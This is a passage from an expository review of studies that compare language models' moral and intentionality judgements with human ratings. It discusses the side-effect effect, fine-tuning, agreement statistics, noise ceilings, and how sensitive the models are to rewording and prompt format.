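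Because the study collected both ratings, it can be used to test roughly whether intention explains permissibility. If the features of a story affected permissibility only through perceived intention, each feature's effect on permissibility would be proportional to its effect on intention. Making the harm a means raised intention ratings by 0.19 points and lowered permissibility ratings by 0.09. Evitability raised intention ratings by 0.33 points, so at the same ratio it should have lowered permissibility ratings by 0.16, but they fell by 0.24. Evitability probably also affects permissibility in another way, since Noor makes nobody worse off if the park was going to close anyway. However, the intervals are too wide to rule out equal ratios.

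### Why the effects were weak

Fränken and colleagues offer two explanations. Their stories are more varied than trolley problems and leave more details uncertain. In particular, the omissions involve a second person, and people may judge failing to stop a colleague differently from failing to interfere with a runaway trolley. Readers may also assume that somebody else would renovate the park if Noor didn't, which would blur the difference between evitable and inevitable harm.

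The means stories may also fail to show harm being used as a means. Noor's story presents depriving residents of the park as something the renovation requires, "as a means to" better facilities, but the residents' disappointment does nothing to improve the facilities. If they were all away that summer, Noor could renovate just as well, so the disappointment is a side effect by Thomson's vanishing test. The closure itself is closer to being a means, since the builders presumably need the site. This is the problem of closeness again, and it may explain why the means label made so little difference. The officer who has a child killed to win approval uses a harm as a means much more clearly, but that harm is far too severe for a set of mild stories.

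The effect of evitability on intention ratings is also puzzling, because on Foot's definition an agent can intend a harm that would have happened anyway, as when a man shoots a rival who is already dying of poison. Participants may have taken the statement about intention to be partly about whether Noor's choice made a difference. If so, the ratings measure more than what she aimed at.

### GPT-4 and Claude 2.1

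Both models, which date from 2023, gave lower permissibility and higher intention ratings when the harm was a means and when it was avoidable. Neither clearly distinguished acts from omissions. Averaged over conditions, their ratings therefore resembled people's. In the workshop paper, which took a single answer at temperature zero, GPT-4 showed consistent effects only for intention, and Claude 2 showed no clear pattern in either rating. The later study changed both the stories and the sampling, so it is hard to tell which change explains the different results.

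The models' ratings matched people's less closely on individual stories. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, a poster by Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues on the same experiment, reports correlations of 0.44 to 0.58 between the models' ratings and people's. A model's ratings could therefore account for roughly a fifth to a third of the variation in the human averages. These correlations were lower for intention than for permissibility. The two models' permissibility ratings correlated with each other at 0.63, but their intention ratings at only 0.30.

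Fränken and colleagues attribute the poorer match on intention to how little the models' answers varied. Both models often gave a neutral answer instead of a judgement, or chose the lowest possible rating. If a model gives nearly every story the same rating, its correlation with people's ratings depends on the few stories it rates differently.

A model's refusals to judge can also be mistaken for attributions of intention. Suppose a model rates the agent's intention as 1 in all twenty samples for one story. For a second story, it answers 1 in ten samples and declines to judge in the other ten by giving the neutral 3. The averages are 1 and 2, so the model seems to attribute more intention in the second story, although it never agreed that the agent intended the harm. This spurious difference is five times as large as the human difference between means and side effects. Researchers can avoid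 the problem by recording refusals separately and reporting how often they occurred in each condition.

The lowest rating isn't necessarily a mistake, either. An architect is unlikely to renovate a park in order to disappoint its visitors, so a model that applies Foot's definition strictly should disagree that Noor intended to disappoint them. The ratings would be stronger evidence of a failure if the set included cases where the agent plainly wants the harm and the models still gave those cases the lowest rating.

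GPT-4 wrote the stories it was later tested on, so familiar phrasing could have given it an advantage, although Claude, which did not write them, showed a similar pattern. Both models could also have responded to the words "as a means to" without working out the causal structure. Stories that conveyed the same structure without naming it would be a harder test.

### Uniform answers from GPT-3.5

OffTheRails measures whether respondents think the agent intended the harm, while tests of the side-effect effect measure whether they think the agent caused it *intentionally*. Knobe's vignette about a chairman who doesn't care whether his programme harms or helps the environment became a natural test for language models because the effect is so large in people.

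In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) reran 14 studies from the *Many Labs 2* project, including one on the footbridge dilemma, on the GPT-3.5 model text-davinci-003, with about 1,000 samples for each. In six of the studies, at least 99% of the samples gave the same answer to a central question. They call this the "correct answer" effect, because the model responded as though a matter of opinion had one right answer. For example, all 1,030 samples called pushing the man off the footbridge impermissible, whereas 17% of the people in *Many Labs 2* called it permissible. Another 982 samples, whose prompts described a person with a random age, religion, education and other traits, also all gave that answer.

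The chairman story was one of the six. Park and colleagues discuss it as a test of intentionality, but the answers they report are ratings of how much blame or praise the chairman deserved. The samples were almost unanimous whichever way the researchers ordered the options, but the answer about praise depended on the order. These averages, on a scale from 1 (none) to 7 (a lot), are calculated from the shares they give:

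| | Blame for the harm | Praise for the help | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, "none" listed first | 7.0 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3.5, "a lot" listed first | 6.6 | 1.2 | 5.4 |
| People in *Many Labs 2* | 6.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

(The human percentages for praise add up to only 51%, so the last row assumes that they should be roughly doubled.)

With the answer options in one order, GPT-3.5 showed no asymmetry between blame and praise, and with the other order it showed a much larger asymmetry than people did. It nearly always chose the last option when rating praise, but it chose the highest rating for blame in both orders, so the harm must have had some influence on its answer. A researcher who used only one order could have published either result, supported by hundreds of consistent samples.

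Another of the 14 studies did ask about intentionality, using a story about a director who encourages either gay or straight couples to kiss. The original study linked disgust to judging the encouragement of gay couples more intentional, but *Many Labs 2* found no such pattern. GPT-3.5 rated the encouragement *less* intentional when the couples were gay, so a model can differ from people without exaggerating a human bias.

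In *Exploring the psychology of GPT-4's moral and legal reasoning*, Almeida and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on intentionality, causation, deception, consent and other topics. GPT-4's answers correlated highly with people's but also differed from them in several systematic ways. Both are possible because a model can rank stories in much the same order as people do but rate them further apart.

### Before and after fine-tuning

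*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) examines where the asymmetry comes from. It compares pretrained models, which have only learned to predict text, with fine-tuned versions, which developers have trained further. All are open models released in 2023 and 2024.

The 80 stories follow the chairman's pattern, half with a harmful side effect and half with a helpful one. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The models rated from 0 to 10 whether he caused the deaths intentionally. Raimondi and colleagues collected 283 answers per story from each model and subtracted the average rating for helpful effects from the average for harmful ones.

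| | Gap when pretrained | Gap when fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, harmful | Fine-tuned, helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.05 | 1.70 | 6.97 | 5.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 1.60 | 8.15 | 6.55 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06 | 1.67 | 8.06 | 6.39 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.09 | 3.08 | 7.76 | 4.68 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 3.83 | 9.92 | 6.09 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.39 | 6.07 | 9.83 | 3.76 |
| People | – | 3.15 | 7.62 | 4.47 |

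Fine-tuning increased the gap in all six models. Size made almost no difference among the Llama models, but the gap grew with size among the Gemma models. The smallest Gemma model came closest to people on both kinds of story, and the largest had nearly twice the gap found in people.

Raimondi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning brings out a bias that pretraining had left dormant. The pretrained models may instead have produced numbers with little connection to the story, which would explain why their averages all lie between 3.5 and 5.6 for both harmful and helpful effects. Adding stories in which someone plainly harms another person on purpose, or by accident, would help decide between these explanations. A pretrained model that separated those cases but treated the chairman's two programmes alike would have a usable notion of acting intentionally, without the asymmetry between harmful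 and helpful effects.

Raimondi and colleagues then tried to remove the effect from three of the fine-tuned models. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers to the next. For one layer at a time, the researchers replaced the fine-tuned model's numbers with those the pretrained model had computed for the same story. At the best layer, the gap fell to 0.00 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and to 0.03 in Gemma-2-9B.

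They describe this as a surgical intervention because average scores on four general tests fell by only 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points. But fine-tuning had raised Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, by 13 points, and the replacement removed 10 of them. It also removed most of what Llama and Gemma had gained on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The intervention seems to undo a fair amount of the fine-tuning along with the asymmetry. Their description would be more convincing if the altered models could still tell deliberate harm from accidents.

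### Which human gap?

Raimondi and colleagues took the human gap of 3.15 points from a small study, Zucchelli and colleagues' *Intentionality attribution and emotion* (2019), which is about the side-effect effect in alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying one's own emotions. Raimondi and colleagues report that 22 people rated 20 of the 80 stories on the same scale from 0 to 10, and they present the comparison as qualitative only.

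The 283 people whose number they matched took part in the first experiment of *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality* (Ngo, Kelly and colleagues, 2015), the source of the 80 stories. The figure does not come from those people, who rated 30 longer versions of the stories on a scale from 1 to 8. The harmful effects scored 1.41 points higher than the helpful ones, which converts to a gap of about 2.0 on a scale from 0 to 10. In *Many Labs 2*, people's ratings of whether the chairman acted intentionally averaged 5.34 for the harm and 2.17 for the help on a scale from 1 to 7, which converts to a gap of about 5.3.

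These conversions are rough because the stories and procedures differ, but they change the conclusion. Only the largest Gemma model has a larger gap than people in all three human studies. The two smaller Gemma models fall between the lowest and highest human figures, and Llama and Mistral fall below all of them. Raimondi and colleagues, however, cite their results in support of the view that models often amplify human biases.

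Repetition may also shrink the gap between people's ratings of harmful and helpful effects. Ngo and colleagues found that as people worked through the stories, their ratings of harmful effects gradually fell and their ratings of helpful effects gradually rose. A model that gets each story without the earlier ones can't show this change.

### Newer models

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanStudy-Bench*, tested ten newer models, including Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, on 12 classic experiments, one of them Knobe's. For each effect, they calculated the probability that the human data and the model's data support the same conclusion. In its simplest form, the score is

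agreement = *π*ₕ*π*ₘ + (1 − *π*ₕ)(1 − *π*ₘ),

where *π*ₕ is the probability, given the human answers, that the effect exists in people, and *π*ₘ is the same probability for the model. The human evidence for these effects is very strong, so *π*ₕ is close to 1 and the score is close to *π*ₘ.

The average score was only 0.40. Models tended either to reproduce an effect clearly or to miss it almost completely. The four social-psychology experiments, which include Knobe's, averaged 0.46. The others cover topics such as first impressions and social norms, so this average doesn't establish whether newer models show the side-effect effect.

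This score would not penalise uniform answers. A model that always called the chairman's harm intentional and never called his help intentional would score nearly 1, even though its gap would be 100 percentage points, compared with 59 in Knobe's experiment. Liu and colleagues therefore also compared the sizes of the effects. They estimate that a faithful repetition with people would score about 0.93 on this second measure, but the best model scored 0.27. Changing the temperature had no consistent effect, so more random sampling does not seem to fix answers that vary too little.

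Most of the models could recognise the experiments, and rewording them changed the first score by at most about five percentage points. Evidently, a model can recognise the chairman story and still answer differently from people.

### Less human-like or less biased?

A model whose answers don't show the asymmetry predicts people's answers badly. Whether it also misjudges the chairman depends on why people answer as they do, which is disputed.

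*The Dual Process model*, a 2025 study of how mental load affects these judgements, calls the usual answer about help logical but the usual answer about harm "not logical", because the agent did not intend the side effect. That argument rests on the premise that people can do intentionally only what they intend to do, which Knobe's finding puts in doubt.

*How (not) to draw philosophical implications from the cognitive nature of concepts* (2014) suggests, as Knobe does, that the asymmetry is part of the concept itself. It cites an experiment in which four-year-olds showed the same pattern as adults as soon as they understood what it means not to care about a bad effect. This doesn't rule out a bias, however, since young children could also be quick to blame.

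Evidence on the role of emotion is mixed. In Ngo and colleagues' brain-imaging experiment, people who reacted more strongly to a harm also called it more intentional. The ratings fitted a sequence from emotion to blame to intentionality better than one in which intentionality came before blame. But the analysis covered only 16 people, who rated their emotions and blame after judging intentionality. *Cold Side-Effect Effect* (2017) reports three studies that found no sign that anger produces the asymmetry. In two of them, making participants angry did not change their intentionality ratings. This counts against the version of the bias account in which anger distorts judgements of intentionality, but blame could still distort them, since people can blame someone calmly.

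Another experiment by Ngo and colleagues suggests that blame for the harm is only part of the explanation. They added a chairman who knows that his plan will turn a product yellow and doesn't care. People rated turning the product yellow as more intentional than helping the environment, although they had almost no emotional reaction to it. Something must therefore also lower the ratings for helpful effects. Ngo and colleagues think people are reluctant to credit someone so indifferent to a good result.

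A gap of zero can thus arise in several ways, and researchers could distinguish them with two additional versions of the story. In one, the chairman wants to harm the environment, and in the other he has no idea that his programme will. The ratings below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| | Wants the harm | Foresees the harm | Foresees the help | Doesn't know of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
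| People | 10 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Model A | 10 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Model B | 10 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Model C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

None of the three models shows the side-effect effect. Model C can't distinguish deliberate harm from unwitting harm, so the absence of the effect doesn't make it less biased than people. Models A and B each apply a consistent rule. Model A treats an effect as intentional only if the agent aims at it, while Model B treats any effect the agent knowingly brings about as intentional. Model A disagrees with people mainly about the harm and Model B mainly about the help, so anyone who calls the human pattern a bias still has to say which rule is correct. The fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral models were a little like Model B. Their ratings of harmful effects were within about half a point of those in Zucchelli and colleagues' study, but they rated helpful effects about two points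 higher than people did.

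## Large sets of ratings and the statistics of agreement

MoCa and OffTheRails vary a few features across a few dozen stories. Other researchers have compared a model's ratings with people's across hundreds of unrelated acts, both good and bad. In *Can AI Language Models Replace Human Participants?* (2023), Dillion, Tandon, Gu and Gray did this with GPT-3.5 and 464 scenarios from earlier psychology studies, ranging from yelling at a server to seriously harming someone. The model's ratings correlated with the human averages at .95.

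Two groups have since argued that this figure is misleading, one because of the statistic and the other because of the scenarios. The dispute matters beyond this study because evaluations of language models' ethical competence focus mainly on whether models match human judgements, according to a survey of 69 papers by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar.

The rating scales in these studies run from very immoral to very moral, so they measure something broader than permissibility. People would say that rescuing a kitten and returning a pen are both permissible, so a permissibility question would not distinguish them.

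### What a correlation can hide

If *h*ⱼ is the average human rating of scenario *j*, *m*ⱼ is the model's rating, and *h̄* and *m̄* are the averages over all scenarios, the correlation is

*r* = Σⱼ(*h*ⱼ − *h̄*)(*m*ⱼ − *m̄*) / √[Σⱼ(*h*ⱼ − *h̄*)² · Σⱼ(*m*ⱼ − *m̄*)²].

The correlation equals 1 whenever the model's ratings rise in a straight line with people's, however steep the line is and wherever it starts. Suppose people give five acts average ratings of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and a model gives them −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. The top of the fraction is 20 and the bottom is √(10 × 40), also 20, so the correlation is 1. But the model's ratings differ from people's by 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2 points. The average of these differences, the mean absolute error, is 1.2.

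The better statistic depends on how the scores will be used. The exaggeration doesn't matter to a researcher who only wants to rank acts from worst to best, and a researcher who has some human ratings can remove it by halving the model's scores. A researcher who wants to use the scores without adjusting them needs the error to be small.

*ChatGPT Does Not Replicate Human Moral Judgments* (2025), by Matthew Grizzard and colleagues, compares text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o with 940 people who rated 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The researchers' main objection is that the models exaggerate, because they tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse. One model used only nine different scores and the other used 16, while the human averages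 took 57 different values. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) summarises the results.

Comparing the number of different scores is slightly unfair to the model, because averages over hundreds of people nearly always differ in some decimal place, while a single person using a nine-point scale can give at most nine different ratings. But the model's repeated scores are a real problem if they are supposed to replace the averages, because the model then gives the same score to acts that people rate quite differently. The count of 52 is also hard to interpret without the sizes of the gaps. If all 940 people rated an act and their ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a gap of only a tenth of a point would be statistically significant.

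Another set of ratings shows how large such gaps can be. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses 30 of the 464 scenarios and lists the average human and GPT-4o-mini ratings for each, on a scale from −4 to 4. The two sets of averages correlate at .99, but the mean absolute error calculated from them is 0.89 points, and GPT-4o-mini's rating is more extreme than the human one for 29 of the 30 scenarios.

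Even the .99 correlation is less impressive than it looks, because people rated all 30 acts as either clearly good (2.4 or higher) or clearly bad (about −2 or lower). A program that gave every good act a 3 and every bad act a −3 would also correlate with people's ratings at .99, with an average error of 0.33 points. GPT-4o-mini's ratings are almost uncorrelated with people's among the 16 good acts (about −.1) and correlate at about .56 among the 14 bad acts. Both figures are imprecise because people rated the acts within each group similarly, but nearly all of the .99 correlation comes from separating good acts from bad ones. The full set of 464 may contain more acts in between, which would make a correlation of .95 across it more impressive.

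### Changing a word or two

Schröder and colleagues had picked the 30 scenarios to rewrite them. They changed the meaning of each scenario while keeping the wording as close as possible to the original, sometimes changing only one letter. In one scenario, Person X cuts the beard off a local elder "to shame him", which they changed to "to shave him". In another, Person X campaigns to release wrongfully convicted prisoners, and they changed "wrongfully" to "rightfully". After excluding people who failed an attention check, they had ratings from 374 Americans, each of whom saw either the originals or the new versions. They also gave both versions to four models, ten times each.

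| | Correlation with people, original items | Correlation with people, reworded items | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | .97 | .46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | .99 | .53 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | .99 | .64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | .99 | .61 | 1.25 |

Centaur is a version of Llama-3.1-70B fine-tuned to predict how people behave in new experiments, using about ten million human answers from 160 earlier ones. It did no better here than the original Llama model.

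After the rewording, people's average rating for the elder's beard rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's went from −3.90 to −3.82. For the prisoners, people's average fell from 2.60 to −1.35, while GPT-4o-mini's went from 3.86 to 3.81. Across all 30 scenarios, GPT-4o-mini's mean absolute error rose from 0.89 to 2.78 points. It rated the reworded items much as people had rated the originals, with a correlation of .98 between the two sets of ratings.

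One possible explanation is that the models had been trained on the test items. The scenarios come from published papers, which may well have been part of the training text, and a lightly edited item could then produce the response to the original. The models were probably not reproducing the published averages, because GPT-4o-mini's ratings were almost a point more extreme. But training on the scenarios could still have affected the ratings even if the models had not memorised the averages. Schröder and colleagues argue more broadly that we should expect a system trained on text to generalise to similar wording, whether or not the meaning is similar. Similar wording can't fully explain the ratings either, since GPT-4o-mini's rating rose from −3.96 to −1.59 when traps for stray cats became traps for rats.

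Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) replied in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments—With the Right Prompts* that some of the reworded items hardly make sense. In one, Person X "rescued a tree from an injured kitten", and in another Person X closes a lift door before "an elderly mosquito" can get in. People rated the reworded items as more confusing than the originals, with average scores of 2.70 and 1.45. The researchers then wrote 72 new versions of old scenarios, changing who was helped or harmed, how vulnerable that person was, or whether the agent acted intentionally. A sample of 727 people, representative of the US by age, gender and ethnicity, rated the new and old scenarios. The ratings of four models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, correlated with people's at .97 to .98 for the old scenarios and .89 to .95 for the new ones.

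This is good evidence that models can rate coherent acts they are unlikely to have seen, and that memorised items account for only a small part of the high correlations. It is less convincing as an explanation of the original finding. On Schröder and colleagues' items, the four models' average error was 1.08 points larger for the reworded versions. When Dillion and colleagues adjusted for how confusing people found each item and how much they disagreed about it, the estimated gap fell to 0.44, with a 95% interval from −0.21 to 1.08. They stress that the remaining gap is no longer significant, but with only 30 pairs of items the interval is wide and extends to the full unadjusted gap.

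Confusion also seems a poor explanation for the largest misses, because the scenarios are easy to understand. One describes a campaign to free rightfully convicted prisoners. In another, a person pays off debts before buying food for their children, which people rated −0.32 on average and GPT-4o-mini rated 3.81. Noise in the human averages can't explain these misses either. About 187 people rated each version. Even for the prisoner scenario, where opinions varied most, the standard error of the average is about 0.2 points, and GPT-4o-mini missed that average by more than five points.

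People misread scenarios too. They gave an average rating of 1.76 to someone who helped a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection, perhaps because many of them read it as *across*. A fairer test would use coherent scenarios, each with a meaning that depends on a single word. It would also report the newest models separately, because the 1.08-point figure pools GPT-5 with GPT-3.5, and GPT-5 may make fewer of these mistakes.

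### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect model would not correlate perfectly with a human baseline, because the baseline is an average over a limited number of people. Suppose that rater *i* gives scenario *j* the rating

*x*ᵢⱼ = *t*ⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ,

where *t*ⱼ is the average the whole population would give, and *e*ᵢⱼ is everything that makes this rater's answer differ from it, such as their outlook, their mood or a careless click. Let *T* be the variance of *t* across scenarios and *E* the variance of *e*. The single-rater reliability is the share of the total variance that comes from real differences between scenarios:

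*ρ*₁ = *T* / (*T* + *E*).

It is also the correlation to expect between two raters. Averaging over *k* raters leaves *T* unchanged and, if their deviations are independent, divides *E* by *k*. The reliability of the average is therefore

*ρ*ₖ = *T* / (*T* + *E*/*k*) = *kρ*₁ / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*₁).

Dividing the numerator and denominator by *T* + *E* gives the last expression, which is the Spearman–Brown formula. If the reliability of a single rater is .20, the reliability of the average of twenty raters is 4/4.8, or .83. This is the expected correlation between the averages of two separate groups of twenty.

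A model that knew every *t*ⱼ exactly would do better than a second group of people, because it would add no noise of its own. Its correlation with the measured averages would be

*T* / √[*T*(*T* + *E*/*k*)] = √*ρ*ₖ,

which is about .91 here. This is the noise ceiling. With five raters per item it would be .75, and with a hundred it would be .98. So a model that matches the baseline better than a second group of people does has not necessarily surpassed people at anything. It may just be less noisy than twenty of them.

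The ceiling matters most when the items are similar. OffTheRails had 20 ratings per item, and the best correlation between a model's ratings and people's was .58. If the single-rater reliability was .20, dividing .58 by the ceiling gives an estimated correlation of .64 with the average ratings of the whole population. The correction is worth making, but most of the gap from a perfect correlation remains.

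When a set includes both rescues and executions, *T* is large and noise has little effect. The averages and standard deviations that Schröder and colleagues list for their 30 original items imply a single-rater reliability of about .76. A single participant's ratings should therefore correlate with the population's averages at about .87, which makes the models' correlations of .97 to .99 look less remarkable.

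The mean absolute error has a corresponding floor. Dillion and colleagues repeatedly split their human sample into random halves and found that the two halves' averages differed by 0.23 points per scenario. A perfect model would miss the full sample's averages by about half that, because the full sample has twice as many people as each half and the model adds no error of its own. The difference between the halves was statistically significant in all 1,000 splits, and they rightly conclude that a model's error isn't important just because it is statistically significant.

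The models' errors were far above this floor. GPT-5's squared errors averaged 1.00, a typical miss of about one point on the nine-point scale. Qwen3-32B, a much smaller model, averaged 0.57, a typical miss of about three quarters of a point. But GPT-5 had the highest correlation of the four models, so which model is closest to people depends on the statistic.

### Repeated samples and respondents

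An average leaves out how much people disagree. To include that, researchers compare the whole distribution of answers. If *p*ₖ is the share of people who choose point *k* on the scale and *q*ₖ is the model's share, the total variation distance is

½ Σₖ |*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ|.

The total variation distance is 0 when the distributions match and 1 when they do not overlap. Suppose half of the people answer −4, the other half answer 4, and the model always answers 0. The averages agree, so the mean absolute error is 0, but the total variation distance is 1. The distance would also be 1 if everyone had answered 1 and the model still answered 0, although that is a much smaller mistake. The earth mover's distance measures how many points the answers would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other, so it is 4 in the first case and 1 in the second.

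The answers of simulated participants, which are repeated samples from one model, usually vary far too little compared with people's. Schröder and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini ten times about someone who executed a squad of surrendering troops, and it answered −4 every time, whereas people's ratings had a standard deviation of 2.37 points. GPT-3.5's nearly unanimous answers to the chairman story are an earlier example.

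A higher temperature would widen the spread of answers, but the samples still wouldn't be equivalent to individual respondents. One person's answers to different questions are connected, because someone who judges one act harshly may be strict in general or may care particularly about honesty. Samples from separate conversations share only the model and the prompt, so a harsh sample on one question can't be matched with any particular sample on the next. Such data can't be used to tell, for example, whether the same people accept both the switch case and the shove.

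The sample size is also misleading. A larger random sample of people brings the average closer to the population's, but more samples from a model bring it closer to that model's own long-run average, which may be far from the population's. In the invented case of Ines and the flooded street, a thousand samples would put the model's share of "yes" answers at 5%, with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, and that share would still be 67 points below people's. Because the thousand samples all come from one model, they count as one observation for a claim about language models in general.

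Dillion and colleagues recommend asking the model how people would respond instead. For each scenario, they compared 500 repeated answers from the model with its direct estimates of either the share of people who would choose each point on the scale or the mean and standard deviation of people's ratings. The direct estimates were generally closer to the human distributions, but the best form of question varied. GPT-5 did well when estimating the shares, while Qwen3-32B gave usable shares for only 81 of the 144 scenarios. GPT-5's estimates of the standard deviation correlated with the real ones at .53, so they indicate only roughly which acts divide people.

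Describing a particular person in the prompt helps less. Dillion and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B the age, sex, country, religion and other details of 16,000 respondents to an international survey on family values and had it answer as each of them. Its answers correlated with the respondents' answers at .28. Some of the mismatch is unavoidable, because people with the same background disagree and a person's answers vary over time.

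GPT-5's confidence is a poor guide to which ratings still need human participants. The model reported less confidence about acts on which people disagreed more (a correlation of −.44), but its confidence was unrelated to the size of its errors (−.02). Schröder and colleagues advise checking the model against people for every new application. This is safe, but it removes much of the saving that made simulated participants attractive.

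### Phrasing, format and irrelevant text

Most of the models changed their ratings too little when Schröder and colleagues changed the meaning, but models can also change their verdicts when the meaning stays the same. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested this with 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models had to assign fault to the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or answer that more information was needed.

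Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, edited each post. The surface edits removed a sentence, changed an irrelevant detail such as the weather, or added an irrelevant sentence. The point-of-view edits retold the post in neutral first-person language or in the third person. For a smaller sample, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also changed the format of the question. They asked for an explanation before the verdict, or moved the instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, a separate message that developers use to set up a model. The table gives the share of verdicts that changed.

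| | Runs disagreed with no edit | Surface edit | Point of view | Explanation first | Instructions moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 21% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 13% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 27% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 30% | 21% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits have little effect beyond the models' ordinary inconsistency, which the first column measures. This seems too generous to the models, because the first column counts any disagreement among three runs, while the other columns compare one new run with the majority of those three. If a model gives its usual verdict 90% of the time and one alternative otherwise, three runs will disagree 27% of the time, but a fourth run will differ from their majority only 12% of the time. The fair baseline for each model is therefore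 much lower than its figure in the first column, and GPT-4.1's figure for surface edits is well above even that first-column figure.

The point-of-view effect is much larger. Retelling a whole post changes more text than deleting a sentence does, so it may also have changed some details or the tone. But two reviewers checked 100 of the edited posts and agreed that the central conflict was intact in all of them.

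Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also added short comments by the narrator. In one dispute, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious, and three of the four models at first blamed no one. When "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced his question about whether he was in the wrong, three of the four blamed him. The facts of the dispute were the same, but a human reader might also take the sentence as a sign of how he treats her.

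For verdicts in categories, such as these, the usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed share of matching verdicts and *p*ₑ is the share that would match by chance, given how often each side uses each category. The original verdicts blamed the other party 55.6% of the time. A program that always blamed the other party would match 55.6% of them, but its kappa would be zero. Across the three structured formats, verdicts matched 67.6% of the time, with a kappa of .55, which implies that about 28% would have matched by chance.

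This form of kappa treats all mismatches equally. A change from "everyone is at fault" to "the narrator is at fault" counts as much as a change from blaming the narrator to clearing them. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva therefore also checked for switches between blaming and clearing the narrator, in either direction, which made up 58% of the changes caused by edits to the posts.

They describe format as the largest influence on the verdicts, though the sample used for the format tests somewhat favours that conclusion. It contained equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, so the most stable verdict, blaming the other party, made up only a quarter of the sample, compared with over half of the full set. Still, the effects are large enough to matter for any comparison with a human baseline. If a model agrees with people on 70% of items and a new format changes 23% of its verdicts, its agreement in that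 format could be anywhere from 47% to 93%. Four models that reason at length before answering still changed 19.4% of their verdicts between formats.

Irrelevant text can also affect a model's moral judgements. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short stories before moral questions. The stories were pleasant (a picnic), neutral (getting ready for work) or unpleasant (a foul smell). In cases with a clearly right answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories lowered the probability that Llama-3.2-3B would choose the right action by more than 30 percentage points. Pleasant and neutral stories lowered it as well, so most of the drop had little to do with unpleasantness. Even in the most affected model, unpleasant stories lowered the probability by little more than 10 points compared with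 neutral ones.

Three of the four models were very small, with three or four billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). GPT-4.1, the only large one, often showed no significant effect. The distractors were also long, averaging 941 characters, while the everyday situations in one of the three tests averaged 57. The effects were smaller and less regular in the test with the longest scenarios, which came from the same Reddit forum.

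Neither study tested its edited versions on people, so it is hard to say whether people would have been steadier. The order and wording of questions also affect people's ratings, and *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) treats it as unsettled whether such effects are larger in models. Shaw and colleagues mention experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so. Those experiments measured behaviour, and critics have questioned their validity.

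It is also hard to decide what counts as a mistake, because two paraphrases may legitimately suggest different things, as the narrator's self-defence did. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing a proposal with its negation, where the answer to one determines the coherent answer to the other. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) goes further and separates the effects of an option's position, its label, the word "yes" or "no" and the verdict attached to it.

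Cheung, Maier and Lieder's study of yes/no phrasing is one of the few to give people and models the same material. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the first of its four experiments gave 13 moral dilemmas and nine collective action problems to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and 285 people from a representative US sample. The same design would work for the Reddit posts. If the third-person versions also changed a quarter of people's verdicts, people would be about as sensitive to point of view as the models are.

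## Surveys across populations

Most of the human ratings described so far came from online participants in the United States and Britain. A model that departs from their average may be close to the average somewhere else, so anyone who uses a human baseline has to say which population it represents. A few research groups have put similar dilemmas to people in dozens of countries, and their results help separate widespread patterns from those specific to particular populations.

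### Millions of volunteers

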